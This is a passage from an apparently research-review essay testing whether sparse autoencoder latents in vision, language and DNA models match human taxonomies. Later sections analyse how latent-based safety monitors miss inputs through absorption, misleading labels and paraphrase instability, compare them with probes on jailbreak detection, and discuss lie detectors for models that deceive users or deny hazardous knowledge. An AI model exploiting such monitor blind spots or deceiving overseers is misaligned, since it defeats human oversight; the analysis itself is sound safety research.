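The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specificity score is the average similarity between a category's images, and mixing two groups almost always lowers it. Suppose two breeds of dog each score 0.7, and the similarity between the breeds is 0.6. The parent "dog" then scores (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65, which passes because it is lower than its children's scores. An invented parent that combines owls and teapots, which also score 0.7 each but have a similarity of only 0.3, scores 0.5 and passes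 by a wider margin. The score can therefore show which of two nested categories is more general, but not whether the general one is a real category. Sibling similarity might show that, but the appendix gives no figure for a shuffled tree. The co-activation scores got no such check, since a perfect "dog" latent is active on every corgi by definition.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared learned latents with the tree directly. They trained one SAE with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the vector that summarizes the whole image. For every latent, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it was active and found the lowest WordNet category that contains them all. They then computed two numbers:

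height = average number of steps from the latent's classes up to this category

coverage = (classes on which the latent is active) / (all ImageNet classes in this category)

A latent for birds in general should have a considerable height and a coverage of 1. In the early layers, the summary vector contained almost no information about the image, so there was no hierarchy to find. At layer 24, most latents were active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird, for a coverage of 0.119, which corresponds to 7 of ImageNet's 59 bird classes. At layer 36, 90 latents covered several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1. Their categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and the group that contains sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion says that early layers align better with the tree, but its own results show the opposite.)

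These matches are evidence that some latents correspond to human categories broader than a single class. But 90 latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, and some of the categories are small. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a latent that responds to both has full coverage. Olson and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly relabelled classes, which would show how many matches to expect by chance.

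Coverage can also be too strict. If a latent responds to all 59 bird classes and to one kind of teapot, the lowest common category is near the root, and coverage falls to roughly 6%. The measures also do not link latents to each other, so they can be used to find a latent for whales but not to test whether it is active whenever a latent for killer whales is. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the same two measures.

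*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether the levels of a size-nested Matryoshka SAE match biological ranks. The researchers trained the SAE on iNaturalist, a dataset of species photographs. They gave it five nested sizes, from 3 to 1,536 latents, to correspond to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most, found the lowest category shared by each pair of images, and averaged the depths of those categories. A latent for a kingdom should score near 1 and a latent for a family near 5.

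| | Kingdoms | Phyla | Classes | Orders | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |

The later levels are more specific on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the two hierarchies can be aligned. But the averages span little more than one biological rank, and the first level is more specific than the second. The design apparently learned a rough order of generality rather than the biological ranks.

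### Language-model latents against human hierarchies

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran the most extensive test on text, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The human hierarchies were the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and species from GBIF, an international biodiversity database. For each category, they chose the latent and activity threshold with the best F1 score on labelled examples, then measured F1 on other examples.

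At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average F1. Larger dictionaries also recovered more parents together with their children. This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider dictionaries. For words starting with "a", Peng and colleagues did see the parent's score fall as the dictionary grew, but it rose again at the largest sizes. Their smaller dictionaries had 32 or 64 active latents per text, while the two largest had 128. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller ones 128 as well. They conclude that excessive sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, which fits the good results of the sparsity-nested SAE on images.

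Their theory also explains when a parent should not be absorbed. In the example of the four dog pictures, the strength of the "animal" latent is 1 minus half that of the "dog" latent. If a picture had a "dog" strength of 3, the "animal" latent would need a strength of −0.5, which is impossible, so absorption would make the reconstruction worse. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be much stronger than its parent, as in this example. Such cases violate activation dominance, so a dictionary could recover the true features in Peng and colleagues' sense and still score low on Grandien and colleagues' dominance measure.

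A parent latent can also get a high F1 score while missing an entire child concept. If 10 of 1,000 texts about birds concern owls, a "bird" latent that misses all the owl texts loses only one percentage point of recall.

Peng and colleagues also extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from the largest Gemini dictionary, using correlations in activity. One chain leads from food to potatoes to hash browns, which a human taxonomy might well contain. Another leads from music to jazz to John Coltrane, a jazz musician rather than a kind of jazz.

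*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tried to count how often such links are taxonomic. It treated a link between two language-model features as taxonomic if they shared at least half of their eight top tokens, and as merely predictive otherwise. By this standard, 99.6% of 916 links in the core of its graph and 95.2% of 3,409 other links were predictive. But the criterion is too strict to show how many links are taxonomic. The eight top tokens for "animal" could easily be common animals such as "dog" and "cat" and include none of the top tokens for "owl", in which case a correct link between "owl" and "animal" would count as predictive.

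Diera and Scherp tested whether their probe had learned which word in a WordNet pair is more general. They swapped the two words in each test sentence, which should have swapped the probe's answer too. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for the pairs labelled "more general", and from 89% to 65% for those labelled "more specific". A probe that had fully captured the direction should have done equally well on both orders. They also trained a version of the probe on SAE latents and switched off the 256 latents with the most weight. This changed a correct answer to a wrong one for 35% of the "more general" pairs and 41% of the "more specific" pairs. Random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect. So some latents carry information about which word is more general, but the experiment doesn't test whether a latent for "animal" is the parent of a latent for "dog".

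### What a test against human judgement would need

Learned hierarchies are still rarely tested against human categories. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that most evaluations of SAEs for images rely on indirect measures or on inspecting examples. *SAE++* (2026), for example, scores a hierarchy by how similar the children of each parent are in a vision model's embeddings, much like the sibling similarity score. Luo and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people. They mention one study, by Wittenmayer and co-workers, in which users assessed the graphs.

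A better test would first match latents to human concepts without looking at the links between them. Klotz and colleagues did this for single concepts, using images annotated by people. They also compared trained SAEs with untrained ones, and only their own two measures reliably distinguished the two groups. Any score for hierarchies should also reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

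The next step would be to compare the links between matched latents with the taxonomy in both directions, including pairs that the taxonomy links but the graph does not, because hard absorption shows up there. The controls matter as much as the score. Zhang and colleagues compared real WordNet families with randomly assembled ones of the same size where possible, but they note that they did not jointly match word frequency, depth in the hierarchy or similarity between the words. Frequency is especially important for graphs built from co-activation, because a latent that is active on many inputs will cover other latents by chance. One could replace each parent with an unrelated latent that is active equally often and see whether the score drops.

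Scoring links that no taxonomy contains would require human judges. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, show how such data can be used, although they studied neither SAE latents nor hierarchies. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard, and compared the ratings with the words' positions along matching directions in Llama models. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 across 32 scales. Each word had about 24 ratings per scale, enough to estimate how much people differ. For hierarchies, several people could judge whether one concept in a pair of latents includes the other, and if so, which. Their disagreements would show how high a score a dictionary could reasonably reach.

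The judges should see the images or texts that activate the latents, not only the labels. A judge who reads only the labels might accept "billiards" under "pool", but would probably reject the link after seeing images of billiard tables next to images of swimming pools.

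## What do models represent that does not fit in a tree?

A tree of categories puts the days side by side under "day of the week", so it can't express that Monday comes between Sunday and Tuesday. It can include temperatures only after someone has divided them into ranges, and it then doesn't show that 20 degrees is close to 21. Language models represent this kind of order and closeness, but a sparse dictionary can make the days or temperatures look like ordinary sets of categories.

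### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds. Sibling categories are therefore reducible. A position on a circle is not, because its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other and at most positions neither is zero.

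To find such features, researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, also had circles for days and months.

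The researchers then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. For each problem, the researchers moved the circular part of the activation to another day's position and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved only 8 problems, about as many as expected from guessing.

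The larger models read the day from the circle, but they may not do the arithmetic on it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because moving a month along the circle would also change the number that goes into the sum.

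It is also doubtful that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, and that adding "very early" or "very late" moves a day slightly towards its neighbour. They took this as a sign that the circle can represent time between days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by at most about a minute, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

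Gupta and colleagues also steered the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. The model therefore seems to represent weekdays as seven separate categories in a circular order. A tree with the seven days as siblings would represent the categories correctly and leave out only their order.

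### How a dictionary cuts a curve

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius one, 51 degrees apart. Four latents that point up, right, down and left can rebuild every day exactly, with at most two active at once and an average total strength of 1.27. Seven latents, one for each day, also rebuild every day exactly, but with a total strength of 1, so any positive L1 penalty favours the seven. Someone interpreting the model would then see seven latents that are never active together, each with a clear label.

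For weekdays, these cuts match the model's own categories. But the penalty would also cut a curve that has no natural divisions. Suppose activations occur all the way around the circle, and n evenly spaced latents cover it with one active at a time. The squared error is largest halfway between two latents:

largest error = sin²(180°/n)

This is 0.067 for 12 latents and 0.017 for 24. A larger dictionary can divide the circle more finely, which looks like feature splitting even though the circle has no boundaries. Latents that cover arcs of different lengths can also look like parents and children. On a circle for the time of day, a latent active from noon to midnight would include one active from 3 to 6 p.m. The inclusion is logically correct, but the start and end of each range come from the dictionary.

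Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem for manifolds, by which they mean curved, low-dimensional shapes such as circles, helices and surfaces. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents S can rebuild every point x on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − (sum of zᵢdᵢ over the latents i in S)‖ ≤ ε

Here zᵢ is the strength of a latent and dᵢ its direction. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. (Latents can't be negative, so two are enough only if the decoder's constant shifts the circle. Otherwise, it takes at least three.)

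An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold may shatter it, so that each latent covers a separate piece and few are active together. Or it may dilute the manifold across many overlapping latents, so that no small group is enough to represent it. Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes and found that they captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at once.

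The researchers then trained five types of SAE, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None of them compactly captured the manifolds tested, which included temperatures, ages, colours, years and days. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. The type of SAE mainly affected the shape of the pieces into which it divided the space. On the plane of the weekdays, for example, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and L1 SAEs by straight lines.

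Most of the SAEs, for example, had some latents for the last digit of a year and others for the decade. The year 1984 would activate one latent for years ending in 4 and another for the 1980s. Neither group of years includes the other, so the latents form a grid rather than a tree, much like the human food categories that cut across each other.

It is also hard to tell which latents represent parts of the same curve. A graph that links latents when they are active together will not link "Monday" with "Tuesday" if the two are never active at once. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents affects each other's activity after accounting for all the others. Two latents that exclude each other more than chance predicts get a strong negative value, which the method treats as a sign that they may belong to the same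 manifold. Without labels, it recovered groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group the researchers had not looked for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the signal.

### Latents that share documents

Other structure in a dictionary comes from relations between concepts or from the texts where the concepts occur. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of structure in Gemma-2-2B.

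The best-known example is the parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". An "is a kind of" tree has no place for this step because it links concepts across categories. The researchers looked for parallelograms among the SAE latents and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for word pairs such as Austria and Vienna, and found that the largest differences in an early layer mainly reflected word length. After they removed such irrelevant differences with linear discriminant analysis, the parallelograms became much clearer. But this method uses the known relations to choose which directions to keep, so some improvement is guaranteed. The result also concerns activations and doesn't show that the SAE latents form parallelograms.

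To find larger groups, Li and colleagues recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens, over 50,000 documents. They grouped the latents by this co-occurrence alone, without using their directions. When they made two groups, one was most active on mathematics and code and the other on English prose. When they made three, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

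They then tested whether latents in the same group also point in similar directions. First, they grouped the latents again, this time by direction. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the agreement for shuffled labels. Second, they used a classifier to predict a latent's group from its direction, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of latents even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance.

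The "mathematics and code" group contains latents that are active in the same documents, so it is not a category in the taxonomic sense. A latent for closing brackets and one for the word "theorem" could both belong to it, though neither a bracket nor a theorem is a kind of mathematics and code. The researchers also named each group after the types of document in which it was most active.

The measure that worked best, the phi coefficient, is the correlation between the presence of two latents across blocks. Suppose that in 1,000 blocks, an "animal" latent is active in 100 and an "owl" latent in 10 of those 100. The owl latent appears only in blocks where the animal latent does, but their phi is only 0.30. Two latents that are each active in 100 blocks and share 50 of them have a higher phi, 0.44, although neither includes the other. Phi is also the same in both directions, so it can't show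 which latent is the parent. An overseer could use these groups to identify what sort of text a model is processing, but not which concepts fall under which.

### A tree stored as distances

A model can also represent a real tree without having a feature for each branch. Evo 2 is an Arc Institute model trained to predict DNA sequences. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the model's activations with the evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The researchers sampled random stretches of each genome, so that similar genes would not make related species look alike, and averaged the activations for each species.

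The researchers linked each species to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two species along the shortest path of links. This approximates distance along a curved surface, like measuring a journey over the ground instead of straight through the Earth. The measured distance rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, which is the total length of the branches between two species on the evolutionary tree, except for the most distant pairs.

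The researchers also trained a linear map to ten dimensions in which the angle between two species predicts their evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98 on the training species and about 0.9 on whole branches of the tree left out of training. These ten dimensions contained about 70% of the variation between species.

The distances between activations can contain a tree even if nothing represents its branching points. Suppose the activations for species A and B are 2 units apart, those for C and D are 2 units apart, and every other pair is 6 units apart. These distances group A with B and C with D, without any activation for their common ancestors. A dictionary with one latent per species would be a flat list, even though the distances contain the branching. Goodfire used the known evolutionary tree to find this surface, and notes that current SAEs do not capture such surfaces well.

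The evidence for the tree is still preliminary, because a high correlation can come mostly from the large gaps between distant groups. A stricter test would build a tree from the model's distances and compare its branches with the real ones. The structure may also simply reflect the frequencies of short DNA sequences, which are similar in related species. The frequencies of sequences of up to four DNA letters predict positions in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Word counts similarly reproduce WordNet's distances.

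### The model that draws a giraffe

In the examples so far, the dictionary divides or misses something the model represents. It could also include a category that the model never uses. Imagine a model that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the word "giraffe" into fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and neck length, and its later layers draw the animal from these numbers alone. No computation in the later layers depends on whether the animal is a giraffe.

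If we now train an SAE on the later layers, the sparsity penalty favours a single "giraffe" latent because the fifty numbers are nearly the same for every giraffe. It favoured one latent for blue squares over separate ones for colour and shape in the same way. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe" beneath "giraffe". These latents would match a human taxonomy well, but they would describe what people asked for, while the drawing depends on size, fur and neck length.

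Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which summarize the patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which are the variables that the model's later computations use. In one example, a sparse autoencoder divides a curve into 500 latents, while the model divides the same curve into 100 directions, with more detail where its computations need it. You can't tell from the activations alone which division the model uses.

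Real language models may be less prone to this problem. They handle far more subjects than a drawing model, so a dictionary may have too few latents to give every animal its own and may learn the shared properties instead. A model could also use both descriptions. One part might look up facts about giraffes while another uses only the animal's size. In that case, a dictionary of animals and a dictionary of properties would each describe part of the computation.

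To find out whether later layers use the category or only the properties, one has to change the activations and observe what those layers do. It is better to change the properties separately, because adding the "giraffe" direction sets all fifty at once and would produce a giraffe in either case. If the later layers use only the properties, shortening the neck should produce a short-necked giraffe with the same patches and legs. The right property values should also produce a unicorn, even if the training data contained none. If the later layers use the category, small changes might have little effect until the drawing switches to another animal.

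More generally, one can change two properties, such as neck length and coat pattern, first separately and then together, and compute for some output:

interaction = (effect of both) − (effect of neck) − (effect of coat)

The interaction is zero if the later layers treat the properties separately. A large interaction suggests that something depends on the combination. But the later layers are not linear, so some interaction is likely anyway. It should therefore be clearly larger for combinations that match a real animal than for combinations that match none.

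Gupta and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the weekdays, and the output changed in steps, which favoured categories. However, steering close to the output gave a smoother change, because few later layers were left to turn a gradual difference into a step. Bhalla and colleagues found smooth changes when they steered temperature and colour at layer 19 of 32. Steering at an earlier layer would be a stronger test of whether the model treats these as continuous.

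*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention that replaces part of an activation can have the expected effect on a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that part. A comment on Apollo Research's post therefore suggests repeating the analysis on a model with randomly reset weights. If a "giraffe" latent also appeared there, it would have to come from the data, because such a model has learned nothing about giraffes.

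## When would a mismatch make an overseer misread a known concept?

When an overseer monitors a model for texts about medicines, errors in the dictionary's hierarchy of medicines matter only if they change which inputs activate the monitored latent, or how strongly.

### A monitor for medicines

Suppose 1,000 texts in a collection are about medicines, and 300 of them are about insulin. The dictionary has one latent labelled "medicine" and another for insulin. Because of absorption, the "medicine" latent is inactive on the insulin texts. A monitor on this latent therefore finds none of the insulin texts and at most 700 of the 1,000 medicine texts, a recall of at most 70%.

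The overseer could easily overlook this. Every text that activates the latent may really be about a medicine, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can be 100%. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a random relevant text scores higher than a random irrelevant one, with a tie counting as half. If 700 relevant texts score above all irrelevant ones, and the 300 insulin texts tie with the irrelevant ones at zero, then

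AUC = 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85

As with the missed owls, a rarer child concept would hardly affect the score. If only 3% of the medicine texts were about insulin, the AUC would be 0.985.

The overseer can repair the monitor by adding the insulin latent, so that either latent sets off the alarm. This works only if the list of children is complete. Suppose 50 of the other 700 texts are about lithium, which has its own latent that the overseer doesn't know about. The monitor now catches 950 of the 1,000 texts, a recall of 95%, but still none of the lithium texts. Each added child can also bring false alarms. The body makes insulin too, so the insulin latent may be active on texts about the pancreas that mention no medicine. With 100 such texts in the collection, 950 of 1,050 alarms would be correct, a precision of 90%.

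Absorption also makes the missing children hard to find. A graph built from co-activation won't link "lithium" to "medicine", and their directions may differ too much to show the connection. The overseer can search the labels for names of medicines, but has to think of each name first, and may have to repeat the search for every new dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that some latents appear or disappear depending on the random seed used in training, and that even these unstable latents can have plausible descriptions. L1 dictionaries were far more stable than TopK ones but reconstructed the activations less well.

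A safer check is to run the monitor on labelled texts about many medicines and compute its recall for each medicine. But anyone who has these texts could also use them to train a probe.

### Labels and strengths that mislead

A latent's label can also name the wrong group. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the best latent for each of many classification tasks. The best latent for recognizing Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but the language model described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". An overseer searching the labels for Italy would have missed this latent, and one using it to monitor for researchers would have received alerts about Italy.

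A latent can do well on labelled examples without representing the concept. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries with core parts frozen at random values also did well when researchers selected the best latents for a task. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

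Other labels are correct but too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for "mentions of living rooms" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. The latent was inactive on the French phrase for "living room" and weaker in every other language they tried than in English. It mainly covers the English expression for the concept its label names.

In soft absorption, the monitored latent stays active, but its strength no longer ranks the inputs correctly. Suppose the "medicine" latent has a strength of 1 on a text about painkillers but only 0.3 on a text about insulin, because a separate insulin latent supplies the rest. A story about a pharmacist's holiday gets 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the story and miss the insulin text, and any threshold low enough to catch the insulin text would also flag the story. Someone who reviews the strongest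 alarms first would also reach the story before the insulin text.

### Small changes of wording

A latent can fail to activate even when the subject of the text hasn't changed. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent. They sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and worked on short excerpts. Of the 1,347 whose descriptions predicted their activity very well, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

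In a blind test, people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Flaws in the new texts therefore do not explain the failures. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider dictionaries.

Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of low sensitivity, but their test could miss the insulin problem. If the "medicine" latent doesn't activate on insulin, none of its 15 examples is about insulin, and nothing in them would prompt the language model to write about it. The latent could then score 100%. The test measures whether a latent is reliable on inputs like its examples, so a high score is little evidence about the rest of the concept.

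Rare latents are less stable than common ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK dictionaries of three sizes on GPT-2, each with three values of k, the number of latents that can be active at once. For rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the averages were:

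| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Latents active on at least half of all inputs stayed active after a paraphrase more than 95% of the time. Rare latents were probably less stable because their scores are often just above the TopK cutoff, where a slight change of wording can push them out. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Training the dictionary to preserve the order of scores near the cutoff raised the rate at which rare latents stayed active by about nine percentage points.

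This matters for the repaired monitor because the children it relies on are often rare latents. Peng and colleagues found that increasing k, the number of active latents, reduced the gaps in parents, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this could make the rare children less stable. Some instability is legitimate, since a latent for a particular expression should become inactive when a paraphrase replaces that expression.

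A change of wording can also change which latents are active. In Bolik and colleagues' experiment, which used 200 sequences of sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun itself. On artificial data with known features, by contrast, sufficiently wide dictionaries mostly kept the old latents and added new ones.

Absorption is probably only part of the explanation, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce it, showed similar losses. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the same noun. Most of these had faded to around zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative values. The model may have used the information before the layer the researchers examined. An overseer who reads only one layer can't distinguish this from a concept that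 was never present.

The experiment counted all latents equally, so it doesn't show that a latent labelled "shovel" turns off when the shovel is yellow. The latents that turned off had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active, which suggests that clearly labelled latents may be slightly more likely to stay active. But recognizing a concept by its full set of active latents is risky, since a harmless adjective can change much of that set.

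### Latents and probes as detectors

A monitor is a classifier, so researchers can compare it directly with a probe trained on the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for 113 tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them, and compared it with five standard methods applied to the activations.

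To avoid choosing the winner with hindsight, they picked the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with the dictionary-based classifiers among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary-based classifier had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but including these classifiers slightly lowered the average AUC on the test data. Including them brought no meaningful benefit with few examples or unbalanced classes either. When the training data contained wrong labels, the dictionary-based classifiers did no better on average than logistic regression, a standard linear probe. They often did worse than it when the test data differed from the training data, as in the French translations.

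In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect a concept that overseers care about more, harmful intent, in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts. Some hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. Others contained a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it had. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

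A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this test. Single SAE latents were generally much worse and didn't fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted those examples and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the probe on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority, partly because of these results.

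A mismatched hierarchy is only one possible cause of the gap. The reconstruction lost information here, whereas in the insulin example the dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly and only the division among latents is misleading. A probe trained on the reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on the final test than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

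Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that even a perfect dictionary might not give classifiers that generalize better than probes. If he is right, the experiment doesn't test how well the dictionary separates the model's concepts. He thinks it would be fairer to let people exclude latents they judge irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC on the French living-room sentences by just 0.024. Most of the loss came from the limited range of the relevant latent.

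*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations, so there is no question about which concepts they contain. The data have 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 form trees where a child is active only if its parent is. The best dictionaries, the Matryoshka type, had an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. A dictionary can therefore detect concepts less accurately than a probe even when every concept is a direction in the activations. The comparison also favors the dictionary, because each latent is scored only on the feature it matches best. With 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 features had no latent of their own and didn't affect the score.

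Zhang and colleagues' study of the geometry of latents used photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They report an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations, compared with 0.897 for the best combinations of latents from a TopK dictionary and 0.752 for those from a ReLU dictionary. Part of the gap reflects the classifier's greater supervision from labels.

Goodfire, which used SAE latents to detect personal information for the company Rakuten, argues that such evaluations may underestimate dictionaries because they mostly used clean labels and test data close to the training data. This is only partly fair, since Kantamneni and colleagues tested wrong labels, and both they and Smith and colleagues tested new kinds of input. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' results does support Goodfire's argument. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel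 of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the panel considerably more often than a probe did, because the probe was trained on the original labels, including their mistakes, and the latent was learned without labels.

### What a probe needs instead

A probe for a named concept does not depend on the dictionary's hierarchy. As in the dog example, suppose a text about insulin has the activation a + i and a text about another medicine has the activation a, where a and i are perpendicular unit vectors. A probe that measures the activation along a gives 1 for both texts, whichever latents the dictionary uses.

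This requires the probe to find a. Suppose all the medicine texts in its training data are about tablets and have the activation a + p, where p is the direction for tablets and is perpendicular to a. The other texts have the activation 0, so the difference between the averages is a + p. A probe along this direction gives 2 for medicinal tablets but only 1 for insulin. It also gives 1 for dishwasher tablets, whose activation contains p but not a. The gap in the examples causes much the same error as absorption. To avoid it, someone must name the concept and supply examples of its different kinds, along with similar inputs that don't belong to it.

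Experiments on lies show how serious this limitation can be. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained linear probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie by Gemma-2-27B. They used both the model's activations and the latents of a dictionary with 131,072 entries. For comparison, they trained probes on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The AUCs were:

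| Kind of lie | Other lies: activations | Other lies: latents | Same kind: activations | Same kind: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

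Using latents instead of activations made little difference. A probe on a whole dictionary can combine a parent latent with its children, so it depends less on the hierarchy than a monitor on one latent does. Changing the training examples made a large difference, although the follow-up question may explain some of it. For denied knowledge, the probes trained on other lies did worse than chance, so they tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

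Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar pattern on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. A probe trained on a generic contrast between honesty and deception had an average AUC of 0.689. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797, though they chose these probes after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

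Training a probe on more kinds of lie helps if they are the kinds it will be used to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on ordinary true and false statements missed two kinds of lie, including those told to please the user, but a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. Moustafa and colleagues also mixed their three kinds of lie, but they tested on kinds absent from the mixture, and the full mixture was never the best training set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight earlier linear probes, also identifies training data as the main difference between them.

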